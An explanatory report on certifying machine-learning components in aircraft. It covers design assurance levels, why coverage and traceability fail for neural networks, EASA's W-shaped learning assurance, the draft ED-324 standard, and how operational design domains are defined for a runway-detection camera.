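# Design assurance of machine learning in aircraft: dataset quality, operating scenarios and unintended behaviour

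## What does certification ask of aircraft software, and where does machine learning fail to fit?

Design assurance is the planned work and evidence an aircraft maker uses to show that it has found and removed the errors it made in development. The more harm an error could do, the more rigorous the work has to be. The maker presents the evidence to a certification authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. In the established method for software, engineers write requirements for what the program must do, trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and test the code against the requirement.

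In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from example data, and nobody writes the rules down. Manufacturers want it for jobs that ordinary programming handles badly. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, mention camera-based navigation, obstacle sensing, speech-to-text and autonomous flight. They summarise the legal requirement as saying that systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. They see no need to change this requirement for models that stop learning before they fly, but they find no accepted way to show that such a model meets it.

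### From failures to levels of rigour

Safety engineers start from the failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the main system safety rule for large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions by severity. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly raises the crew's workload. A major one reduces margins significantly and may injure people. A hazardous one may kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, or overload the pilots so much that nobody can rely on them to fly accurately. A catastrophic one kills many people and normally destroys the aircraft.

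Each class has a limit on how often it may occur. For a catastrophic condition, the limit is about one in a billion per flight hour. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours. In the FAA's wording, the event must not be expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. A catastrophic condition must also not result from any single failure.

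Ceilings like these suit parts that wear out, but a software error is in the program from the first day and can cause harm whenever certain inputs trigger it. Engineers used to catch design errors by exhaustive testing, and the FAA still accepts that for simple systems. For complex systems it may be impossible, because nobody can list all the possible states or because there are too many tests to run. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe. The required level of rigour is called the design assurance level (DAL), and it runs from A, the highest, down to E.

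ARP4754B, from the engineering body SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems. Under it, the maker identifies the functions, works out what happens if each one fails, designs an architecture, and assigns requirements and a DAL to each piece of software or hardware. DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, covers the software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. The European body EUROCAE publishes the same texts of ARP4754B and DO-178C as ED-79B and ED-12C. Both authorities accept DO-178C as a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that a legal requirement is met. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective that applies at the software's level.

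The table lists the failure conditions alongside the software levels. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, and the coverage criteria come from its *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Worst failure condition | Ceiling per flight hour for that condition | Software level | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | as B, plus modified condition/decision coverage |
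| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | as C, plus every decision |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | as D, plus every statement |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 | every requirement |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | nothing |

The probabilities apply to the failure conditions. A DAL grades the rigor of development work, so "Level A" does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours.

The largest increase in the table is from Level D to Level C, where the number of objectives more than doubles. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. In their reconstruction, the Level D argument runs from system requirements to high-level software requirements to the finished program, and Level C adds the detailed design. They also observe that the whole argument depends on the system requirements and a separate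 safety process. If those requirements are wrong, a team can satisfy every objective in DO-178C and still build software that does the wrong thing.

### One requirement, followed into the code

In an invented example, an aircraft needs a warning that sounds when the crew is about to land with the wheels up. The system engineers allocate this function to software, and the software team writes a high-level requirement: the software shall sound the warning when height is below 500 feet, airspeed is below 160 knots and the landing gear is not locked down.

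Low-level requirements come next. These have to be detailed enough for a programmer to work from without asking anything further, so they name the input signals and their units, and they settle what happens when the height reading is invalid. The programmer then writes the code, of which the core is short:

```
warn = false;
if (height < 500 && speed < 160 && !gear_locked)
    warn = true;
```

The team records which code implements each requirement and traces every line of code back to a requirement, so that no requirement is missed and no code is there without a reason.

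Testers write their cases from the requirement, not the code. In one case, the aircraft is at 400 feet and 140 knots with the gear up, and the warning must sound. In another, it is at 600 feet, and the warning must stay silent. From Level C upwards, testers also feed in abnormal inputs, such as a negative height.

Structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that these tests have executed, is measured only after this. The level determines how demanding the measure is. Statement coverage takes one test here, because a test in which all three conditions hold runs every statement above. Decision coverage takes a second test, in which the "if" comes out false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* explains that the standard doesn't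 require every combination of conditions because the number soon becomes prohibitive, while MC/DC ideally takes one more test than there are conditions. That means four tests rather than eight for the three conditions here, and 11 rather than 1,024 for ten conditions.

A research report by the FAA gives this measurement two purposes. It shows how complete the requirements-based tests are, and it supports the claim that the software contains no unintended function. The second purpose matters most for machine learning, and it is easy to see at work. Suppose the programmer added a line during flight trials to stop the warning from annoying the test pilots:

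```
if (test_mode) warn = false;
```

No requirement mentions a test mode, so no tester writes a case that switches it on. The assignment never runs during testing, and the coverage report marks it as not executed. NASA's software engineering handbook gives four possible explanations for such a gap: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead or extraneous code, or deactivated code meant for another configuration. Each calls for action, and in this case the team deletes the line.

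The check works because functions correspond to particular pieces of code. An unrequested function usually needs some code of its own, which stays unexecuted until a test exercises it. Coverage and test results can each catch errors that the other misses. If a programmer typed 5000 instead of 500, the coverage report would show no gap, but the test at 600 feet would fail.

DO-178C does not state this reasoning explicitly. Holloway and Graydon found it difficult to discern the standard's warrants, the reasons why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. This makes the standard harder to adapt to machine learning, because you can't replace an objective with an equivalent until you know its purpose.

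### Learning from examples

Vidot and colleagues give the example of a camera system that finds the runway. Nobody can describe, in text or in an engineering model, every way a runway may look through a particular sensor in every weather and light. So the developers collect images instead, possibly millions, and label each one with the right answer, such as where the runway is. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning.

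The model is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from roughly random weights. The training program runs an example through the formula, measures how far the output is from the label, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In older forms of machine learning, experts chose which features of the data the model should use, such as edges or colours. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that in deep learning the model learns the features too. Vidot and colleagues consider only offline learning, in which the developers freeze the weights before the model goes on board, so it does not learn in flight.

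Developers split their examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, and the validation set to compare candidate models and choose settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the number of layers. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how the finished model performs on new examples. The sets are separate because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, and developers who keep picking whichever model does best on the validation set end up fitting that set as well. The split can't reveal a gap in the data if all three sets come from the same collection, because the gap will be in all of them.

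### Where the chain breaks

A neural network small enough to check by hand shows what goes wrong. Let it take over one part of the gear warning, the decision whether the aircraft is below 500 feet. (Nobody would use a network for this. The point of the toy is that we know the right answer.) A neural network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes on the result. This one has two inner units, which pass on zero whenever their sum is negative. With the height h in hundreds of feet, suppose training ends here:

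```
a     = max(0, h)
b     = max(0, h - 20)
score = 5 - a + 2*b        (warn if score > 0)
```

Suppose also that every example in the collection lay between 0 and 2,000 feet. In that range b is zero, the score is 5 − h, and the network warns only below 500 feet. It is right on every training, validation and test example. Above 2,000 feet, b is no longer zero. At 2,500 feet the score is −10, still correct, but above 3,500 feet the score is positive, so the network wrongly reports that an aircraft at 4,000 feet is about to touch the ground.

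Training left the weight on b at 2, its random starting value, because b was zero in every example, so changing the weight would not have changed any error.

Would the conventional checks find this? Start with coverage. The code that runs a network is a loop that multiplies, adds and compares with zero, followed by one comparison at the end. Test it at 300 feet and at 1,000 feet. At 300 feet the sum in a is positive and the sum in b is negative, so both outcomes of the comparison with zero occur in a single run. The two tests together produce both outcomes of the final comparison. Every statement has run and every decision has gone both ways, and as each decision contains only one condition, MC/DC is complete too. Two tests have reached the coverage criterion for Level A, both have passed, and the false alarm is still there. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne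 Machine Learning Certification*, make the same point about full-sized networks, where they say a single test case can give 100% coverage. (Counting which units a test activates, instead of which lines it runs, would flag b here. Whether such neuron coverage helps in networks of realistic size is another matter.)

In the hand-written program, the test-mode function was on a separate line that the tests missed. The network uses the same lines and the same seven numbers to produce both the correct behaviour and the unrequested false alarm, so the coverage report shows no gap that needs explaining. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) raises the broader concern that even where existing standards can be applied to machine learning, the result may not meet the intent of certification.

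Traceability fails as well. The lines of code trace only to "multiply, add, compare", and the same lines would run a runway detector if someone loaded other weights. The weights determine the behaviour, but no individual weight traces to a requirement. Even the 5 doesn't simply represent the 500-foot limit, because you could multiply the 5, the −1 in front of a and the 2 by any positive number and every decision would stay the same. An engineer can still find the fault by algebra when there are seven round numbers, but nobody can do that with millions of weights. Vidot and colleagues conclude that tracing can no longer demonstrate that the implementation is complete, and that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent unexpected behaviour learned in training.

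How serious this mismatch is depends on the software level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned system can satisfy the DO-178C objectives at Level D despite major incompatibilities between the two development methods. That seems right, but partly because structural coverage does not apply at Level D and the detailed design plays no part in the argument. The toy network, tested at 300 and 1,000 feet, could also pass at that level. The objectives that presuppose readable code apply from Level C up.

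### The industry's gap analysis

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, and more than 500 engineers joined. Its first product was a statement of concerns, published in spring 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), numbered ER-022. It reviews the system, software and hardware standards against the way developers build learned models, as groundwork for a new standard (ARP6983/ED-324). EUROCAE describes the purpose as understanding how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee concluded the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. The committee plans to keep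 those methods for everything around the model.

A later committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarizes how machine learning differs from conventional software engineering. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge that people have put into requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but nobody can directly understand the design of a complex learned model. Engineers can also trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but they cannot do this for the low-level design that machine learning produces.

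In the keynote *EUROCAE WG114*, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), three of the European group's leaders, sort the difficulties by the work they create. Specification is hard because developers use machine learning when a problem is difficult to specify. Robustness and verification include detecting unintended behaviour and abnormal inputs. Explainability is difficult because models rely on correlations, while explanations require causes. Under data, they list completeness and bias, and also ask how datasets might contribute to the specification.

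If the dataset is the specification, nobody can call the dataset wrong. The toy network agrees perfectly with its examples, so by that standard it has no fault. To identify the fault, someone must state, independently of the data, that the warning must also be right at 4,000 feet.

So evidence is missing on three questions. Is the data good enough, with correct labels and examples from all the operating conditions in which the model will have to work? What are those conditions? And what does the model do that no requirement specifies?

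None of the three questions can be answered on its own. Engineers can't judge whether a dataset has "examples from everywhere" until they have fixed the operating conditions. For a runway camera, unlike a height threshold, they can't be sure in advance which conditions matter. They may list fog and darkness but omit glare on wet concrete, and learn of the omission only when the model misbehaves on some image. The operating conditions also determine where engineers search for unintended behaviour, and the search relies mostly on data, so gaps in either leave gaps in the search. Even good data would not rule out unintended behaviour, which Vidot and colleagues trace to inadequate learning processes as well as to bad data.

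Findings can also lead engineers to revise the data or the operating conditions. Once they know about the false alarm at 4,000 feet, they can collect examples from higher up and retrain the network, or they can forbid its use above 2,000 feet without changing its weights. The altitude limit is easy to apply because the aircraft measures its height. The aircraft has no equally simple instrument for telling whether the runway ahead resembles the ones in the training images.

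## Which rules and standards cover learned components?

At the end of 2026, the texts written specifically for learned components are guidance, proposals and drafts, and none is binding on manufacturers. EASA has a concept paper and proposed specifications, SAE and EUROCAE have a draft standard, and the FAA has a roadmap. A neural network that affects safety must still meet the same general legal requirements as any other equipment on board, including the limits on failure conditions.

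For now, the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on the evidence for each project. EASA can record the agreed approach in a Certification Review Item, a document for points that the published rules leave open, and says it may use one to bring its concept paper into a project. The guidance then matters a good deal to that applicant, though nobody else has to follow it.

### EASA's W-shaped process

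EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The levels describe how people and the system share the work. At Level 1 the system assists a person, for instance by pointing out traffic. At Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3, which Issue 2 does not cover, it works with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from design assurance levels. A system that only advises the pilot is Level 1, but the effect may be severe if the pilot follows wrong advice close to the ground.

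EASA calls Issue 2 a first set of usable objectives and says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Following it does not guarantee approval. It covers information security, ethics and human factors as well as engineering. Because a learned component's behaviour can't be traced from requirements to code, Issue 2 replaces that tracing with learning assurance, EASA's name for the activities that cover data, training and the trained model.

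Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They go down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each stage against the requirements at the same height. Learning assurance puts a second V inside the first, which makes a W. EASA first published the idea in 2020 with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based flight systems. The steps run as follows:

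1. **Requirements.** System engineers pass requirements down to the ML constituent, meaning the model together with the data processing it needs. The team adds its own requirements and states the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the constituent is designed to work.
2. **Data management.** The team writes requirements for the data, then collects, labels and prepares it. It divides the data into training, validation and test sets and checks them against those requirements.
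3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the team chooses the type of model, the training algorithm and the measures of performance. It also fixes the software and hardware on which training will run.
4. **Training.** The training program adjusts the weights, and the team compares candidate models on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** The team runs the chosen model on the test set. It also examines whether small changes to the input upset the output and how the model copes with adverse conditions. Poor results send the team back to an earlier step.
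6. **Implementation.** Engineers freeze the model and convert it to run on the aircraft's processor. The result is called the inference model.
7. **Verification of the inference model.** Engineers test the converted model on its target hardware and check that conversion has not spoiled what they established in step 5.
8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** People who did not do the work check that the team managed the data properly and followed its own learning process.
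9. **Verification of requirements.** The team tests the whole constituent against the requirements from step 1. Conventional system testing takes over from there.

The first V ends with a trained model, and the second ends with that model installed on the aircraft. They have to be separate because converting the model to run on aircraft hardware can change its behaviour. Aircraft processors may store the weights with fewer digits than the computers used for training do. In the toy height network of the previous section, a 2% error in the weight on *a* (−0.98 instead of −1) would move the warning threshold from 500 feet to about 510, and testing the original model again would not reveal the change.

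In the same toy example, the first two steps let the team find a gap in the data before training. Suppose the network is required to work from the ground to 45,000 feet. When the team checks the data against that range, it finds no examples above 2,000 feet.

The same check is less reassuring for a runway camera, because the team can carry out every step and still miss glare on wet concrete if nobody put glare in the ODD. The W-shaped process sets out when engineers should check that the data is complete and that the model performs on new inputs, but it does not include a proven method for either check. EASA acknowledges this. It calls the means of compliance in Issue 2 "anticipated" and expects to complete them from certification projects, industry standards and research, notably the EU-funded project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP).

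### From guidance to European rules

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the main EU law on aviation safety, so that the Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones for AI used as a safety component. Article 108 does not itself impose the requirements on aircraft makers.

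EASA opened a rulemaking task in June 2024 to do this. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2 and divide it into four subtasks: write a generic framework for AI, write its means of compliance and guidance, adapt the rules of the domains named in Article 108, and adapt the rules of other affected domains, such as aerodromes. Regulation (EU) No 748/2012 on initial airworthiness, which governs how aircraft designs are certified, is first on the long list of regulations to amend.

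The generic part is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It contains an explanatory note and detailed specifications called DS.AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but EASA later listed 10 March 2026 as the closing date, which made it four months. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology. EASA wants to apply them first to the domains named in Article 108 and possibly to others later.

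The clearest change from Issue 2 is in legal form. EASA applies the concept paper through individual projects and can adjust it for each one, whereas detailed specifications would give every applicant the same published text. The link to the AI Act also involves rearranging some of the ethics objectives. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list these objectives beside the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. He marks some to stay unchanged and others, including overreliance on the system, to move into the human-factors guidance. The slides do not suggest changing the W-shaped process.

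The specifications won't do much alone, since the domain rules have to call for them. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the generic material and the two sets of adaptations separately:

| Part of the task | Public consultation | Planned outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generic specifications, means of compliance and guidance | November 2025 to March 2026 | EASA decision in 2027 |
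| Adaptation of the domains named in Article 108 | planned for the first quarter of 2026 | Commission regulation and EASA decision in 2027 |
| Adaptation of other domains, such as aerodromes | planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 | 2028 |

Binding rules for aircraft would come from the proposal in the second row, which appears to be late. EASA's list of public consultations, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, had no second AI proposal at the end of May 2026. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) mentions only the first. A Commission regulation in 2027 now looks optimistic, because EASA still has to consult the public, answer the comments and send the Commission an opinion.

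EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent, and two families of techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, without labelled examples. Symbolic AI works from explicit facts and rules. The rulemaking task is based on Issue 2, so these additions will probably reach the regulations later than the rest of the guidance.

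### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and a plan of work but imposes no requirements on applicants. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can assess a learned system before it flies, much like other software, but a learning system may have changed since the authority approved it. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses and build experience from there.

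EASA and the FAA share that caution but organise the work differently. EASA is writing a framework specifically for AI and then connecting it to each domain. The FAA prefers to work within its existing system and rely on industry consensus standards for the detail. Part of the difference comes from the AI Act, which obliges European rule-makers to address AI by name. The authorities also disagree about language. EASA has a chapter on "human-AI teaming", while the FAA warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people and organisations.

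EASA's approach gives applicants a detailed text to work from now, although parts of it may change. The FAA's approach avoids fixing requirements before anyone has much experience, but it makes progress depend on the standards committees. In August 2025, the SAE and EUROCAE committee presented its draft at an FAA technical meeting on machine learning. EASA is counting on the same committee to help complete its means of compliance, and has marked its own rulemaking for harmonisation with other authorities. If the committee's standard is good, the differences between the two frameworks may affect engineering work less than legal work.

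### The draft industry standard

The standard is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its central idea is the ML constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as a bounded set of one or more models, with the data processing they need to run, that engineers treat as a single entity for assurance.

The boundary has to include the data processing because a model's behaviour depends on how its inputs are prepared. Suppose developers train a runway detector on images shrunk to a standard size by one program, but the aircraft uses another program that blurs the edges slightly. The weights are unchanged, but the model now receives images that differ from those it was trained on. An assurance case for the weights alone would miss this.

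A constituent may contain several items, such as a program that prepares the images and a separate chip that runs the network, or it may be part of one larger software item. In both cases, the system engineers work under ARP4754B until they assign requirements to the constituent. The new standard then covers the development of the model, and the existing software and hardware standards still apply to the code and electronics that run it.

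The August 2025 presentation describes Draft 7 of the first issue. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic, but it covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. The committee left information security and human factors to other documents. An applicant in Europe who met the whole standard would therefore still need to address much of EASA's guidance.

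The same presentation says that a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect, but it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means "within the permitted error". A runway detector that misses one image in a thousand could then be correct if its requirement allows that many misses. The system engineers who set the threshold therefore have to know how one missed image affects the landing, and whether misses occur singly or in long runs on the same foggy approach.

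The committee has struggled to finish ED-324. SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from 1 August to mid-September. The committee was then planning a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. It gave a target of 30 June 2027 for the supporting information, the worked use cases and a study of what reinforcement learning would require. Even if the main text appears on time, engineers will have to apply it for some months without the use cases.

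### Why stop at Level C?

Draft 7 prohibits use of the standard for items above DAL C. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit and the exclusion of models that learn in service as safeguards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee wants experience with moderate risks first.

There is a good engineering case for this. Moving from level C to level B means moving from possible injuries to possible deaths. It also makes the permitted frequency of the failure condition about a hundred times lower, which takes correspondingly more statistical evidence to support. The conventional answer at the higher levels is more rigorous work on requirements, design and code, but a trained model lacks the chain from requirement to code. Extra rigour in the remaining activities would be welcome, though nobody has shown that it makes up for the missing chain.

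The committee's stated reason supports having a cap, but the case for setting it at Level C is weaker, because that reason does not show that the draft's methods are good enough for Level C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that a learned system can already satisfy DO-178C at Level D. If that is right, the first issue of the new standard makes only one more level available for airborne equipment, although it should also improve the evidence at Level D.

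The cap means the standard can't be used for systems that need Level A or Level B. A camera system that guides an aircraft all the way to touchdown needs Level A if a wrong output could fly the aircraft into the ground and nothing else would prevent it. Any model whose error could by itself lead to a hazardous condition needs Level B.

However, the cap applies to the item, and the manufacturer assigns item levels after designing the architecture. ARP4754B allows a lower level for one of two independent items if a fault in that item alone would have a milder effect. So a manufacturer could add a conventional monitor, developed to Level A, that compares the camera's position estimate with one from satellite navigation and disconnects the camera when they disagree. If a camera error could then have at most a major effect, the camera could be Level C, even though a failure of the whole function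 could still be catastrophic.

The drawback is that the camera is useful only where the monitor works. A manufacturer may want it specifically for landings without satellite navigation, where this monitor has nothing to compare the camera's output with.

Similarly, Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper anticipates limits on applications at Levels A and B, to be revisited with experience, and advises against lowering the assurance level of items inside an ML constituent. That rules out training two different networks and treating each as a safeguard against the other's failures to justify a lower level. Two networks trained on similar images may well fail on the same ones, and a manufacturer would need evidence that they are independent, which is no easier to obtain than evidence about a single network.

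## How are the permitted operating conditions defined?

A manufacturer that follows EASA's concept paper defines the operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the corresponding set for the ML constituent, defined in enough detail to guide engineers' data collection. Aircraft makers already record their products' operating conditions, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for ML constituents.

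### From the concept of operations to the ODD

Defining the permitted operating conditions starts with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, what they want to achieve with it, and how tasks are divided between people and the system. It includes scenarios for normal use and for when the system is not performing as it should. For example, a camera system that finds the runway on approach might estimate the aircraft's position over the last three nautical miles, and the pilot would take over whenever the estimate stops.

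The OD follows from this and covers the distances, flight paths, airports and weather. The team then refines the OD into the ODD. Under Objective DA-03 in Issue 2, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. Some parameters have no counterpart because they apply only to the sensor, not to the aircraft as a whole. For a camera, these include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

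The ODD can be narrower than the OD. If the aircraft may approach in rain but the model performs poorly in rain, the team can limit the model to dry weather. Rain is still in the OD, so another part of the system has to do the model's job when it rains. In exceptional cases, EASA also accepts an ODD that is wider than the OD on one or a few parameters, to improve the model's performance. For a system that works only up to a 10° bank angle, a team might train the model on angles up to 12° so that 10° is no longer at the edge of what it has learned, while still limiting the system's use to 10°.

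The permitted range for one parameter can also depend on the value of another. Three nautical miles from the runway, an aircraft can be a few hundred metres to one side and still land normally, but at half a mile it can't. A single range for sideways distance would be too narrow far from the runway or too wide close to it.

### A published ODD for a runway camera

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, work through this for Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), an open dataset of synthetic and real runway images. They use "ODD" at both levels. Their system-level ODD, which corresponds to EASA's OD, begins with six parameters that together describe a cone of positions and attitudes on approach.

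| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | distance along the runway's centreline to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | slope of the line from the aircraft down to the aiming point | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | angle to the side of the centreline, measured at the aiming point | 4° either side |
| Yaw | direction of the nose relative to the runway | 10° either side |
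| Pitch | nose up or down relative to the horizon | 8° down to level |
| Roll | bank | 10° either side |

The aiming point is a pair of markings 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Because the position is defined by angles, the permitted sideways offset automatically shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. A limit of 4° to the side allows about 390 metres at three nautical miles and 65 metres at half a nautical mile.

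Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the domain to cases where the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway, because an object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. They also required the runway to be fully visible and to have the "piano", the row of stripes near its threshold. They further restricted the domain to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not draw bad weather or realistic night scenes. They no longer needed this last restriction when they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator.

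A drawing tool set the limits of a landing system, which is a little uncomfortable, but the process allows this as long as the engineers report each restriction to the system level. Someone at that level must then decide whether a landing aid that works only in clear daylight is worth having.

The table also doesn't show that, on these definitions, the minimum distance conflicts with the rule that the runway be fully visible. At 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, from the aiming point, the aircraft is already about 150 metres past the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't see the near end. Cappi and colleagues report no hidden corners in the synthetic images, so either the images don't cover that stretch or their distances are measured from another point.

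### From aircraft position to pixels

In LARD's example, the learned component receives an image and draws a box around the runway. The ODD for that task is at first the infinite set of images a camera could see during a landing. Cappi and colleagues call this set unexploitable, and nobody can check a dataset against it.

Geometry makes part of it checkable. One matrix converts the positions of the runway corners into coordinates centred on the camera, and another projects those onto the image, using the camera's focal length. In the simplest case, with the wings level and the runway straight ahead, the calculation reduces to one line:

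```
pixels from image centre = focal length in pixels × tan(angle from camera axis)
```

A hypothetical camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and points straight along the aircraft's nose. The aiming point is between 2.2° and 3.8° below the horizon. It appears lowest in the image when the nose is level and the path is steepest, at 3.8° (133 pixels) below the centre. It appears highest when the nose is 8° down and the path is shallowest, at 8 − 2.2 = 5.8° (203 pixels) above the centre. The limits on the aircraft therefore require the aiming point to lie between 133 pixels below the centre of the image and 203 pixels above it, which a program can check for every labelled image.

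An image can pass this test and still come from outside the cone. For an aircraft on a path of only 1° with its nose 5° down, the aiming point appears 4° above the centre of the image, well inside the limits. The team could detect this case from the runway's shape, because a runway looks flatter from a shallow path. They therefore need to use several image properties together. This is still the easy part of the task, because the geometry is exact.

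Weather has no such formula. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into contrast and brightness, with a stated rationale for the translation. For the content of the scene they ask experts to sort what a person uses to recognise a runway:

- Primary concepts are essential, such as the four-sided outline and the main markings.
- Secondary concepts help, but the detector must manage without them. The control tower and tyre marks on the runway are examples.
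- Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the vegetation or nearby mountains, should make no difference.
- Quaternary concepts rule a runway out, as cars and a central divider do for a motorway.

The sorting changes with distance because the markings may be invisible from a few kilometres away. A motorway can then have every primary feature of a runway that the camera can still make out.

### Normal and unusual data

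Once engineers have defined the ranges, they can classify data by how it relates to them. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) drew up the categories in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* as groundwork for the SAE and EUROCAE standard, and EASA uses largely the same ones. The examples below apply these categories to the LARD ranges.

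| Type | Meaning | Example for the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | correct data inside the ODD, away from its limits | 1.5 nautical miles out on a 3° path, wings level, clear daylight |
| Edge case | one parameter at the limit of its range | the same approach with 10° of bank |
| Corner case | two or more parameters at their limits | 10° of bank at 3 nautical miles |
| Outlier | at least one parameter outside its range | 15° of bank |
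| Inlier | wrong data that falls inside the ODD because of a handling error | an image from 4 nautical miles, logged as "4", which a program reads as kilometres and converts to 2.2 nautical miles |
| Novelty | data inside every listed range that belongs outside, because the ODD lacks a parameter | glare from wet concrete in clear daylight after a shower |

(Kaakai and colleagues' formal definition of a corner case says "at least one" parameter, which would turn every edge case into a corner case. They describe the infeasible kind as having two or more.)

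Some corner cases, which combine the limits of several parameters, are infeasible. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's take-off conditions, with speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. An aircraft would not be standing still at 15,000 feet because no airport is that high, so this combination is outside the ODD. Defining the ODD by two separate ranges would wrongly include it.

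Inliers and novelties are the troublesome types because every recorded value looks acceptable. Engineers can in principle find an inlier by comparing it with an independent source, but for a novelty they have nothing to compare. In Kaakai and colleagues' example of a novelty, the model receives only altitude and Mach number and responds wrongly in warmer air because nobody made temperature a parameter. They warn that in-flight monitoring may also miss novelties, since engineers who could detect the condition would already have put it in the ODD.

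### Working down from the system

In the method of Kaakai and colleagues, the team takes the portion of the OD that the system engineers have allocated to the constituent and describes it with parameters in three categories: the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of its systems. It then narrows the model's range further where there is too little data. In the take-off example, data from below sea level is scarce, so the model's range starts at zero feet, while the constituent's range still starts at −1,300 feet.

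Next, the team goes through the types of data at each level and asks how each could affect the model, what requirement follows, and what would reduce the risk. For example, a take-off at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a legitimate input for the constituent. The model must therefore never receive it, and a filter that passes the case to another function could meet this requirement.

The method is useful because it makes the team decide who deals with each kind of input. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate it but do not test it, and say its validation rests largely on agreement in the standards committee and endorsement by regulators. Their example includes a mistake that the analysis would not necessarily prevent. The requirements could overlook heavy cargo aircraft, which can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, and the omission would then be discovered in service.

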